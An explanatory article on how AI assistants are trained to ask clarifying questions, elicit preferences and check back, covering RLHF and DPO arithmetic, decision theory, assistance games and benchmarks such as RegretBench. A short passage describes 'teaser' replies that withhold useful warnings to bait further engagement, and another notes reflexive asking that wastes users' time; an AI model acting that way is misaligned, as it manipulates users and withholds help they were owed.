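# Training AI assistants to ask users for feedback and preferences: methods and side effects

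## What it means for an assistant to ask for feedback

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program built on a large language model that carries out requests made in ordinary language. Assistants also ask users what a request means, which of several options they prefer, whether a draft is good enough and whether they want anything more. Any part of a reply that asks one of these questions is a feedback invitation. Some invitations bring in information that improves the answer. Others come from reflexive asking, which means asking at about the same rate whether or not the user's response could improve the result. Developers shape this behaviour by training the model, writing rules for it and adding instructions to the product it runs in.

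A turn is one side's contribution to a conversation, up to the point where the other side can respond. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer puts before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. An agent is an assistant that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a code runner, often for many steps before it returns to the user. A behaviour specification is a developer's written account of how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). In the *Model Spec*'s message format, the model generates the marker that ends its turn and yields control, so an agent that asks a question stops working while it waits for the answer.

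### Five replies to one request

Suppose a user types "Plan a three-day family trip" and nothing else. The request and the five replies below are constructed.

| Kind | Constructed reply | When it comes | What it asks for | What the assistant could do with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | No plan yet. "Where are you starting from, and how old are the children?" | Before the work is done | A meaning or a missing fact | Plan a trip that this family can take |
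| Preference elicitation | No plan yet. "Would you all rather be by the sea or in a city?" | Usually before the work | A taste or a value | Choose among plans that would all be possible |
| Check-back | A full plan, then "Does this look right?" | After a piece of work, or just before an action | A judgement or an approval | Revise the plan, or go ahead and book |
| Closing offer | A full plan, then "Would you like me to add a packing list?" | After a finished answer | A wish for more | Write the list |
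| Teaser | A full plan, then "One booking mistake costs most families a whole day. Want to know what it is?" | After an answer that looks finished | A wish for more | Supply what it could have put in the plan |

An assistant asks a clarifying question because it cannot properly fulfill the request as it stands. Whether it needs to ask can depend on what it already knows about the user, even when the wording of the request is the same. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, and the recommended reply asks whether the user means the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Yomiuri Giants of Japanese baseball. If the assistant's memory of earlier conversations shows that the user follows San Francisco, OpenAI accepts a direct answer.

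The distinction between clarifying questions and preference elicitation is less sharp, and OpenAI does not make it. Its 2025 document counts it as a clarifying question when the assistant asks whether a Valentine's card for a husband should be romantic, funny or a mix. But the request is clear enough, and the question is about the user's taste, which makes it preference elicitation. The same reply also asks for memories of the husband, which are facts that only the user has. The two kinds of question differ in what happens if the assistant doesn't ask them. A family with a toddler cannot use a trip plan made for teenagers, but a family that likes beaches can still use a plan full of museums, even if it enjoys the trip less.

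A check-back asks the user to make a judgement. When a user asks for an opinion on a haiku, OpenAI's recommended reply gives an opinion and ends with "Is that what you were going for?" An assistant can also check back before it acts. If the action is sensitive or irreversible, OpenAI wants the request for confirmation to state what information will be sent and to whom. How much the assistant learns depends on whether the user can judge. For example, parents can tell at once that a travel plan has too much driving in it, but they are much less likely to notice that the last ferry leaves an hour earlier than the plan assumes.

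Check-backs and closing offers often come in the same place, and the first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) grouped both under "follow-up questions", which ask whether the problem was solved or whether the user would like more detail. It treated clarifying questions, which reduce ambiguity about the task, as a separate kind. Check-backs and closing offers deserve separate names because a user's reply to "Did that solve it?" can reveal that the answer failed, while a reply to "Would you like more detail?" usually can't, since a user who declines may be satisfied or may have given up.

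OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 16, 2026 describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that reduces what the company calls "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". Many ordinary closing offers also begin with "If you want", so an offer is a teaser only if the assistant hints at something valuable and leaves it out. In a family's trip plan, for example, it is reasonable to ask before adding a packing list, which many families would rather not scroll through, but a warning about a mistake that would lose the family a day belongs in the plan. If the user has to type "yes" to find out what the mistake is, the assistant learns nothing about the family or the trip from that reply.

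### Two borderline cases

A question placed at the end of a response, like a closing offer, can be a clarifying question that came late. A workable test is whether the user's answer would change what the assistant has already written or only add to it. In a constructed example, a plan puts a six-kilometre walk on the second day and ends, "Should I swap the walk if one of the children is in a pushchair?" The second day will not work for a family with a pushchair, so the plan was unfinished and the question is a clarifying one. An offer to write a packing list would be a closing offer, because accepting it would leave the existing plan unchanged.

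OpenAI says an assistant may ask clarifying questions straight away or "after gathering information and sketching candidate plans". One of its sample replies combines a closing offer and a clarifying question in one sentence. When a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant lists those in Rochester, New York, then invites the user to ask for more about any of them or to say if they meant a different Rochester. More about the colleges would extend the list, while a user who meant Rochester, Minnesota, would need a different one.

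In the other hard case, the assistant states an assumption instead of asking a question. For example, "I have assumed two adults and two children under ten, travelling by car" (constructed again) lets the user correct the assistant without being asked to. OpenAI recommends stating assumptions where a question would be trivial and waste the user's time. In one of its examples, a developer wants some Python code translated into JavaScript, with only code in the reply. The good reply includes a comment that the code is for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The bad reply is a question about where the code will run.

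A bare assumption of this kind is not a feedback invitation, because it requests nothing. Adding "tell me if that's wrong" makes it one, with or without a question mark. Counting question marks to estimate how often an assistant asks for feedback will therefore miss the Rochester reply.

### Questions in the text and buttons on the screen

The model writes all five kinds of invitation as part of its reply. Products also make requests for feedback that the model doesn't write. ChatGPT collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models, Google occasionally shows two responses to the same prompt side by side and asks the user to choose one. ChatGPT does this too, and a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Stupid Feature*, quotes the wording: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better."

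Programmers build the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons into the interface, so retraining the model would not remove them, and removing them would not stop the model from ending its replies with an offer. The user's answers are also used differently. If a parent planning a trip types that the children are four and seven, the assistant can use that in its next reply. A thumbs-down goes to the developer as data, which may change a later model for everyone but will probably do nothing for this family's trip. The later effect can be large. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, OpenAI used ChatGPT's thumbs data as a reward signal when it trained the April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

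Side-by-side choices irritate some users. *Stupid Feature* describes receiving two answers that differed only in the capitalization of the first word, and at other times having to choose between two wrong answers. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, another poster describes deleting the chat whenever the comparison appears. Two posts can't show how common this irritation is, but they raise the question of what a model can learn from a choice between two bad answers.

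### Training, in the order in which it happens

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions. A model at this stage continues text, so it might treat "Plan a three-day family trip" as an item on a to-do list and write the next item.

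Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example conversations in which the assistant replies as the developer would like. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers; the fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that its "ideal responses" come from humans or existing models. A model trained on examples full of clarifying questions or closing offers will tend to produce them too. When an older model writes the examples, its habits could pass to the newer one, though this is conjecture.

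Preference labels come next, each recording a rater's judgment that one reply is better than another. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, had raters mark on a scale from 1 to 8 which of two responses to a prompt was more helpful, meaning which they personally found more useful. The scale has no midpoint, so a rater who sees a tie must still favor one response by marking 4 or 5. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had trainers rank several alternative versions of a message from a real conversation.

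In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, showed crowdworkers two replies at each of the model's turns. The worker chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from it. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant. When they later compared the workers' choices with their own, average agreement was only about 63%, where chance would give 50%, so the labels are noisy. Each label also compares whole replies at a single moment. A rater who compares a question about the children's ages with a complete itinerary judges the question before anyone has answered it, which can count against asking.

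People cannot rate every reply that a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model, which learns from the preference labels to give any reply a score. It often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned assistant with an added layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out for language models. The probability that reply A beats reply B is the logistic function σ of the difference between their scores:

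$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose reply A has a score of 2.0 and reply B a score of 0.5. The formula converts the difference of 1.5 into about an 82% chance that the rater picks A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.20 if the rater picked A and 1.70 if the rater picked B, so a surprising label shifts the scores more than an expected one.

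The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both leaves it at 82%. When both replies are bad, the reward model therefore learns from the label which one was less bad, but not that both were wrong.

In the reinforcement learning stage the assistant writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The whole procedure, from labels to adjusted assistant, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its usual objective is

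$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

where x is the prompt, y the reply, π the assistant under training and π_ref the fine-tuned model it started from. The second term measures how far the assistant has drifted from that starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. Without it the assistant could wander into kinds of text on which the reward model's scores mean little. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts with rankings to train the reward model and 31,000 without any human labels for this last stage. Bai and colleagues refreshed both the reward model and the assistant with new labels about once a week.

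The score applies to the whole reply, so the algorithm can't directly identify which sentence earned it. If raters slightly favour replies that end with an offer, or if offers tend to appear in replies that raters like for other reasons, training can make offers more frequent. It is again conjecture whether any particular assistant acquired its closing offers this way. Developers also no longer rely on one score. OpenAI wrote in the same May 2025 account that its reinforcement learning uses reward signals from various sources.

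Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the variant without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known solution of the objective above: the best assistant takes each reply's probability under the starting model, multiplies it by the exponential of r/β, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

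The rescaling factor Z depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both replies in a pair and cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference of their scores. That leaves how much more or less likely the assistant is to write each reply than the starting model was, and training can work on this quantity directly. Training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, and it adjusts the assistant most on pairs that the assistant currently ranks in the wrong order.

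In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with, on tasks including summarization and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that DPO is much simpler to implement and more stable to train. DPO still learns from the same kind of labels as those methods, so if raters preferred the instant itinerary to the question about the children's ages, it lowers the probability of the question relative to the itinerary, without using a separate reward model.

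## When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking when the expected gain from acting on the user's answer outweighs the user's time and attention, the delay, and the risk that the user gives up and leaves. Some training methods account for these drawbacks by subtracting a penalty for every extra turn.

In a constructed example, a right result is worth 10 to the user and a wrong one 2, since even the wrong trip plan may contain a good restaurant. The assistant's best guess is right with probability p. If the assistant asks first, its result is right with probability q, and asking costs c. The two expected values are

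$$\text{guess: } 10p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 8p \qquad\qquad \text{ask: } 2 + 8q - c$$

so asking pays when 8(q − p) exceeds c.

If the user's answer settles the matter completely (q = 1), an assistant whose guess is right six times in ten (p = 0.6) should ask whenever the cost of asking is below 3.2. If its guess is right nine times in ten (p = 0.9), the limit falls to 0.8. If the assistant sometimes misreads the answer or botches the work afterwards, so that q = 0.9, the limits become 2.4 and zero. In the second of these cases, asking makes the result no more likely to be right, so an assistant that asks reflexively interrupts the user for no benefit.

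The 8 in the formula is the difference in value between a right result and a wrong one, and it grows with the stakes. If the assistant is about to pay for a non-refundable booking and a wrong result has a value of −90, the difference is 100. Even at p = 0.99, a question that removes all doubt is then worth asking if the interruption subtracts less than 1 from the value of the result. For an ordinary trip plan at the same p, the limit would be 0.08. The same arithmetic applies to requests for permission during long tasks. Whether these are worth making also depends on q, because a user who approves the booking without reading it doesn't change the probability of a right result.

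### Estimating the gain

In decision theory, the expected value of perfect information is the expected gain from learning a fact before acting on it. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, used this idea to rank clarifying questions on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In their example, a user needs help configuring environment variables on the Ubuntu operating system. It is useful to ask which version of Ubuntu the user has, but the make of the wifi card is irrelevant. Asking whether the user has one exact version and kernel is too narrow, because the likely answer, "no", rules out very little.

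Their formula scores a question k about a post x by going through the possible answers a:

$$EVPI(k \mid x) = \sum_{j} P(a_j \mid x, k)\; U(x + a_j)$$

P is the probability of getting that answer, and U measures how useful the post would be with the answer added. The formula leaves out the value of responding straight away and the burden of asking. Neither omission matters much for ranking questions about one post, since the value of responding straight away is the same for every question, and short questions impose about the same burden. But an assistant can't use the formula to decide whether to ask at all.

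Rao and Daumé trained neural networks to estimate P and U from about 77,000 posts, each with a question somebody had asked and the answer it received. They then had pairs of experts judge ten candidate questions for each of 500 posts. At least one expert had marked the method's top choice as best in 27.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% for a random choice and 25.2% for a similar network that did not model the possible answers separately. The experts rarely agreed on the single best question (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they agreed far more often on which questions were acceptable, and most posts had several reasonable ones.

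An assistant also needs some estimate of p. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) gets a rough substitute by giving the same request to several language models and grouping their responses by meaning. It then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ s log s, where s is each group's share of the responses. If five models all agree, the entropy is zero. If four agree and one differs, it is 0.50 with natural logarithms, just over the 0.45 threshold at which the method first marks a request as needing clarification. To choose among questions, *CLAIM* simulates a user's answer to each, gives the models the request again with that answer added, and keeps the question that reduces the entropy most.

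Disagreement among models is an imperfect guide to p. Yang and colleagues note that models give different responses to some requests where a reasonable assumption would do, and similar responses to others where an essential fact is missing. For example, five models might offer five different lists of gift ideas, any of which would please the user, or all assume the same wrong starting city for a trip. The researchers therefore have another model judge the request itself, and a further model settle conflicts between the two signals. Entropy also doesn't measure the stakes, so the same disagreement gets the same score whether it is over a restaurant or a non-refundable flight.

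### The argument from uncertainty about what people want

The theoretical case for assistants that ask questions comes from assistance games. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values and must learn more from what the human does.

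In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A robot that considers every θ equally likely does best with 50 of each, for an expected reward of 50. If it knew θ exactly, it could expect about 67.8. Now suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below a third, two paperclips when it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. A robot that sees this single choice can expect 66.7, so in this example one well-chosen question would give it nearly all the benefit of knowing θ exactly.

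The human has a reason to reveal their preference to the robot, because the robot's output is worth much more than the human's own two items. At θ = 0.49, two staples would be worth slightly more to the human than one of each, but in the best solution the human makes one of each to show the robot that the preference is nearly even.

Applied to an AI assistant, the argument for asking needs six premises:

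1. The assistant's aim is to give the user what the user wants.
2. The assistant is uncertain what that is.
3. The user knows.
4. The user's answer would tell the assistant something about it.
5. At least one answer the user might give would change what the assistant does.
6. The expected improvement is greater than the cost of asking.

Uncertainty about a user's preferences justifies a question only if the answer could change the assistant's response. An assistant looking up a train time may be unsure whether the user prefers beaches to museums, but knowing wouldn't change the time it reports.

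The game assumes that people know their preferences, but they cannot always state them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on learned rewards, points out that an efficient solution to the game might simply be for the user to pass the parameters to the agent and for both to then run an ordinary learning algorithm, but a family planning a holiday has no list of parameters to pass on. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally, but their method still requires the human to have full information about the reward. It can therefore allow for a user who expresses a preference badly, but it doesn't help with one who hasn't formed a preference yet.

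This objection lowers q, sometimes a great deal, but the argument still holds. Parents who cannot say in advance how much driving is too much can still spot it in a draft, so showing them one may get a better answer than asking an abstract question, though for some preferences no question will help.

A question can also shape the answer. Suppose an assistant asks a family, "Would you all rather be by the sea or in a city?" A family that would have picked the mountains has to choose between two other places. If they say "the sea", the assistant may treat this as a preference they had all along. The game cannot represent this problem, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static, so nothing the robot does can alter it. The objection matters most for questions about preferences, since asking about facts such as the children's ages doesn't change them. It is also harder to answer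 than the first objection, because a family that has come to want the sea may be satisfied with the trip, and its satisfaction wouldn't show whether the question had steered it.

### A benchmark that charges for questions

Counting right answers will not show whether an assistant asks well, since an assistant can reach the right answer after pestering the user. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, addressed this in July 2026 with RegretBench, a test built from 6,664 ambiguous requests. Each has several hidden intents, such as the different forts called Fort Amsterdam. A simulated user, played by GPT-5 Nano, has one of these intents in mind and replies to the assistant's questions, up to a limit of five questioning turns. The score for a conversation is

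$$R = U - C - P$$

where U is 1 if the assistant settles on the right intent and 0 otherwise. C is the number of tokens the assistant writes, multiplied by a fixed weight. P adds up penalties for questions that fail to separate the possible intents, questions asked after the matter is settled, vague or contradictory replies from the user, and failure to answer before the limit.

C therefore includes no fixed amount per turn. It increases with the length of the question but leaves out the user's effort, such as having to find a booking reference, so it is only a partial stand-in for the c in the formula.

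Regret is the difference between a model's score and that of a reference planner, a program that chooses questions using the benchmark's own list of intents and distinctions. Normalised regret divides this difference by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer. A value of 0 means the model scored as well as the planner, 1 means it did only as well as the best immediate answer, and anything above 1 means it did worse than that. The table ranks the models by reward on the factual questions, with a cooperative user. "Reasoning" means the model writes out intermediate working before it replies.

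| Model | Reward | Success | Questions per conversation | Token cost | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (reasoning) | 0.659 | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| GPT 4.1 | 0.658 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.624 | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (reasoning) | 0.609 | 73.2% | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 0.595 | 79.6% | 1.15 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
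| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.567 | 79.9% | 1.39 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash (reasoning) | 0.566 | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.565 | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| GPT 5 Mini (reasoning) | 0.550 | 77.4% | 1.18 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.486 | 75.0% | 1.63 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano (reasoning) | 0.484 | 71.7% | 1.45 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.466 | 63.9% | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
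| Nemotron 3 Super 120B (reasoning) | 0.461 | 70.7% | 1.15 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.439 | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 0.274 | 39.1% | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.02 |
| K2Think V2 (reasoning) | −4.236 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 4.58 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout and GPT 4.1 find the right intent about equally often, but Scout ranks twelve places lower because it asks nearly twice as many questions and collects more penalties. If the score ignored tokens and penalties, Scout would rank fourth. K2Think V2 is the extreme case. It succeeds in three conversations out of four, but the deduction for its tokens is more than four times the credit for a right answer. It asks about 3.4 times as many questions as GPT 4.1, but its token deduction is about 40 times as large, so its poor score mostly reflects how much it writes. By contrast, K2-V2 almost never asks and is right only 39% of the time.

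Small differences in rank deserve little weight because, for five of the sixteen entries, the published reward does not equal success minus the published cost and penalty.

When Ta and colleagues made the simulated user vague or contradictory, models asked more questions but gained little from them. Qwen 3.5 Flash, with reasoning, asked 1.07 questions per conversation with a cooperative user and 2.33 with a contradictory one, while its success rate fell from 71% to 67% and its reward from 0.57 to 0.40. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate barely changed, but it also needed more questions. In product search, where the assistant has to find out which of several products the user wants, none of the three models tested did meaningfully better than an immediate recommendation, as measured by normalised regret (lower is better). Maverick scored 0.99 and Qwen 1.07, while Grok 4.1 Fast did much worse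 at 2.01.

RegretBench cannot show how often models ask needlessly about clear requests, though real users send many of them. Ta and colleagues removed requests where one reading dominates, such as a question about what Neymar is known for, and their simulated user is equally likely to have any of the listed intents. Both choices make a model's best guess less likely to be right, so a model that asked one sensible question every time could score well.

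### What happens after the user answers

The formula depends on q as much as on p, and q can be surprisingly low. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on conversations about financial tables. In one conversation, the user asks for a product category's net sales without giving the year, so the assistant has to ask for it. GPT-4o played the user and judged the final answers.

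Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification. Afterwards, Llama correctly chose to ask on 68% of ambiguous questions and Qwen on 71%, and both still answered about 99% of clear questions directly. The final answers improved much less. Even after rightly asking for clarification, Llama gave a correct final answer only 28% of the time and Qwen only 18%. If q were 0.28, a question in the constructed example would be worth at most about 2.2, even if the assistant's unaided guess were always wrong.

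Su and Healey identify answering after clarification as the main problem, but their measure also counts cases in which the model asked about the wrong thing and the simulated user replied "irrelevant". The models also answered only 38% and 36% of clear questions correctly, so much of the failure is probably ordinary difficulty with tables and sums. The remaining gap, 10 percentage points for Llama and 18 for Qwen, is consistent with trouble asking the right question or using the reply, though ambiguous questions may simply be harder. Larger models would likely do better, so these figures are not an estimate of q for current assistants, but they do show that q needs to be measured.

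Part of the trouble may come from spreading information over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the numbers in later turns.

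Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across turns than when it was given complete. Models given all the pieces in a single message kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause. Splitting the instruction across turns made the models' best runs only somewhat worse, but it more than doubled the gap between good and bad runs for the same instruction. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, performance dropped even when the instruction was split across only two turns, the minimum for a clarifying question.

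The loss is smaller in newer models but persists. Li, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in September 2026 in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, and the losses varied widely between tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar loss in question answering, whether or not the model can retrieve documents.

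Asking may still be useful despite these results. Laban and colleagues found that models often propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on that first attempt when new facts arrive. An assistant can avoid this by asking before it drafts. Li and colleagues tested the influence of earlier replies by replacing them with "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final response again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this corrected 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. The average gain over all tasks was small, at 0.027, and results on coding tasks got worse, so earlier replies sometimes contain work that the model needs.

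Restating the facts also helps. In Laban and colleagues' test, a final message repeating everything the user had said raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77. It scored 93 when given the original complete instruction. An assistant could raise q similarly by combining the user's answers into one full statement of the task before starting work, though in that test the simulated user did the restating.

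### Asking or stating an assumption

An assistant can also state its guess, proceed, and let the user correct it. This takes almost no effort from the user when the guess is right. When it is wrong, the outcome depends on whether the user notices and how much work the correction undoes.

The constructed example extends to this case. Suppose asking lowers the value to the user by 0.5 and always leads to the right result. Suppose also that users who read a wrong assumption notice it four times in five. Correcting it then always works, except for the irreversible booking, where the correction comes too late. When it works, the wasted reading and waiting lower the value by 2.

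| Situation | Guess silently | State the assumption and proceed | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip plan, p = 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Trip plan, p = 0.6 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Irreversible booking, p = 0.99 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

For a trip plan with these numbers, stating the assumption is better than asking once p is above about 0.84. The threshold is higher if the user is less likely to spot the error, as with an assumed ferry time, or if the assistant would do hours of work on a wrong assumption before the user sees anything. It is lower if the user has gone to bed, because a question would halt the work until morning.

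None of the experiments above compares the two directly. RegretBench scores the assistant's final interpretation of the user's intent, so the user has no chance to correct an assumption after that. The findings on multi-turn conversations give some reason for caution about proceeding, since a model that has written a plan around a wrong assumption may keep parts of it after the user objects. Correcting one sentence is safer than correcting a long draft, and a user who gets a badly wrong draft may do better to start again with all the details in one message.

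An assistant can also ask about some missing facts in a request and assume others. For the family trip, it could ask where the family is starting from, because it has little basis for a guess and a wrong one would ruin the whole plan. It could assume a moderate budget and say so at the top of the plan, where a parent will see it and can change it in a few words.

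## Why ordinary preference labels discourage clarifying questions

A preference label usually reflects the inconvenience of a clarifying question but not its benefit to the user, because the rater has to choose between responses before anyone has answered the question.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) describe asking several assistants in May 2024, "Who is the highest paid football player?" GPT-4 named two soccer players at Saudi clubs, while Gemini named an American quarterback. Neither asked which sport the user meant.

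A rater labelling this request would see it once, next to two replies. Suppose one names Cristiano Ronaldo and the other asks, "Do you mean soccer or American football?" The rater can use the first reply immediately. The question contains no information about pay, and the rater has to compare the two replies without seeing the answer that would follow it.

In a constructed case, 100 raters label this pair. Sixty have soccer in mind and prefer the direct answer. The other forty have American football in mind, so the direct answer is wrong for them and they prefer the question. To fit these labels, the Bradley-Terry formula needs a difference d between the two scores that gives the direct answer a 60% chance of winning:

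$$\sigma(d) = 0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

The direct answer therefore scores 0.41 higher, although it suits only 60 of the 100 raters and asking the question would have led to an answer that suited all of them one turn later.

Reinforcement learning can then turn this modest lead into a habit of almost always answering directly. The optimal assistant weights each reply by the exponential of r/β. When β is 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their own training, a difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the direct answer by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. An assistant that began by writing the two replies equally often would end up asking less than 2% of the time. With β at 1, it would still ask 40% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, so the figures show only how strongly a 60–40 split can be amplified.

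### Votes leave out how much is at stake

Showing raters the next turn would not be enough to fix this. Suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic, that a right result is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 2, and having to answer a question reduces the value to the user by 1.

| Raters | Direct answer | Question, then answer | Better for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 who mean soccer | 10 | 9 | Direct answer, by 1 |
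| 40 who mean American football | 2 | 9 | Question, by 7 |
| Average over all 100 | 6.8 | 9 | Question, by 2.2 |

Even if all 100 raters saw both conversations through to the end and voted for the one that served them better, the direct answer would still win 60 to 40. The 60 soccer raters would prefer it because it gives them the same answer without the interruption. A majority vote gives their small gain the same weight as the much larger loss of the other 40.

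*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) likewise notes, about a pair in which one reply was much worse than the other, that a ranking doesn't capture the size of the difference. Lambert's eight-point scale lets raters say how strongly they prefer a reply, but the basic Bradley-Terry formula uses only which reply won. Labels would favour the question in this example only if someone found out what happens after the assistant asks it, and the scoring averaged the outcomes instead of counting votes.

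### Labels that look one turn ahead

Zhang and colleagues did both. They started from questions that people had typed into Google, for which up to five annotators had each looked for an answer in Wikipedia. Annotators sometimes gave different answers because they had read the question differently. The researchers treated each distinct answer as a separate simulated user who was expecting that answer, and then produced labels in four steps:

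1. One model proposes six clarifying questions, and another gives a direct answer.
2. A model trained to play the users replies to each question on behalf of each user.
3. A further model uses each reply to give that user a final answer.
4. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. The direct answer scores the share who expected it in the first place, and it wins any tie.

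In the football example, asking the question would score 100% if the final answers were correct, while answering directly would score 60%. Ties go to the immediate answer, which discourages questions that help nobody.

The researchers first fine-tuned three models on clarifying questions written by GPT-4, then applied DPO with these labels, using about 65,000 search questions. The test set had 1,960 questions. Annotators had marked 1,172 of them as ambiguous, and these had an average of 3.7 acceptable answers each. GPT-4 played the users in the test.

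For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also ranked the clarifying questions with Starling, an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. In another comparison, they ranked the questions by how probable the expected answers became after the user replied. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of expected answers it found.

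| Training | How often it asks | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | Never | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | Always | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then Starling's rankings | Always | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then probability of expected answers | Always | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| The same, then share of users served | Always | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
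| Fine-tuned to ask or answer | 12%, 40%, 43% | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| The same, then share of users served | 56%, 57%, 61% | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Starling, a reward model trained on single replies, did not reliably identify useful clarifying questions. Training on its rankings improved on plain fine-tuning by 2.4 points for Llama 2, made little difference for Gemma and slightly hurt Llama 3. Labels based on the share of users served beat Starling's rankings by 4.4 to 5.6 points.

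Zhang and colleagues speculate that assistants tend to answer directly because of how developers collect preference labels, but this explanation remains untested. Their experiment used Starling to compare clarifying questions only with each other, so it doesn't show whether single-turn labels favour a direct answer over a question. It also didn't measure human raters' choices, because Starling was trained on AI feedback and the new labels came from simulated users.

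The last two rows of the table concern when to ask. After training on the new labels, all three models asked more often and gave better final answers. Answering directly counted as correct when the request was clear and the model's own answer was right. By this standard, the Llama 2 model decided correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random decisions with the same share of direct answers. But its decisions matched the annotators' judgements of which requests were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random ones.

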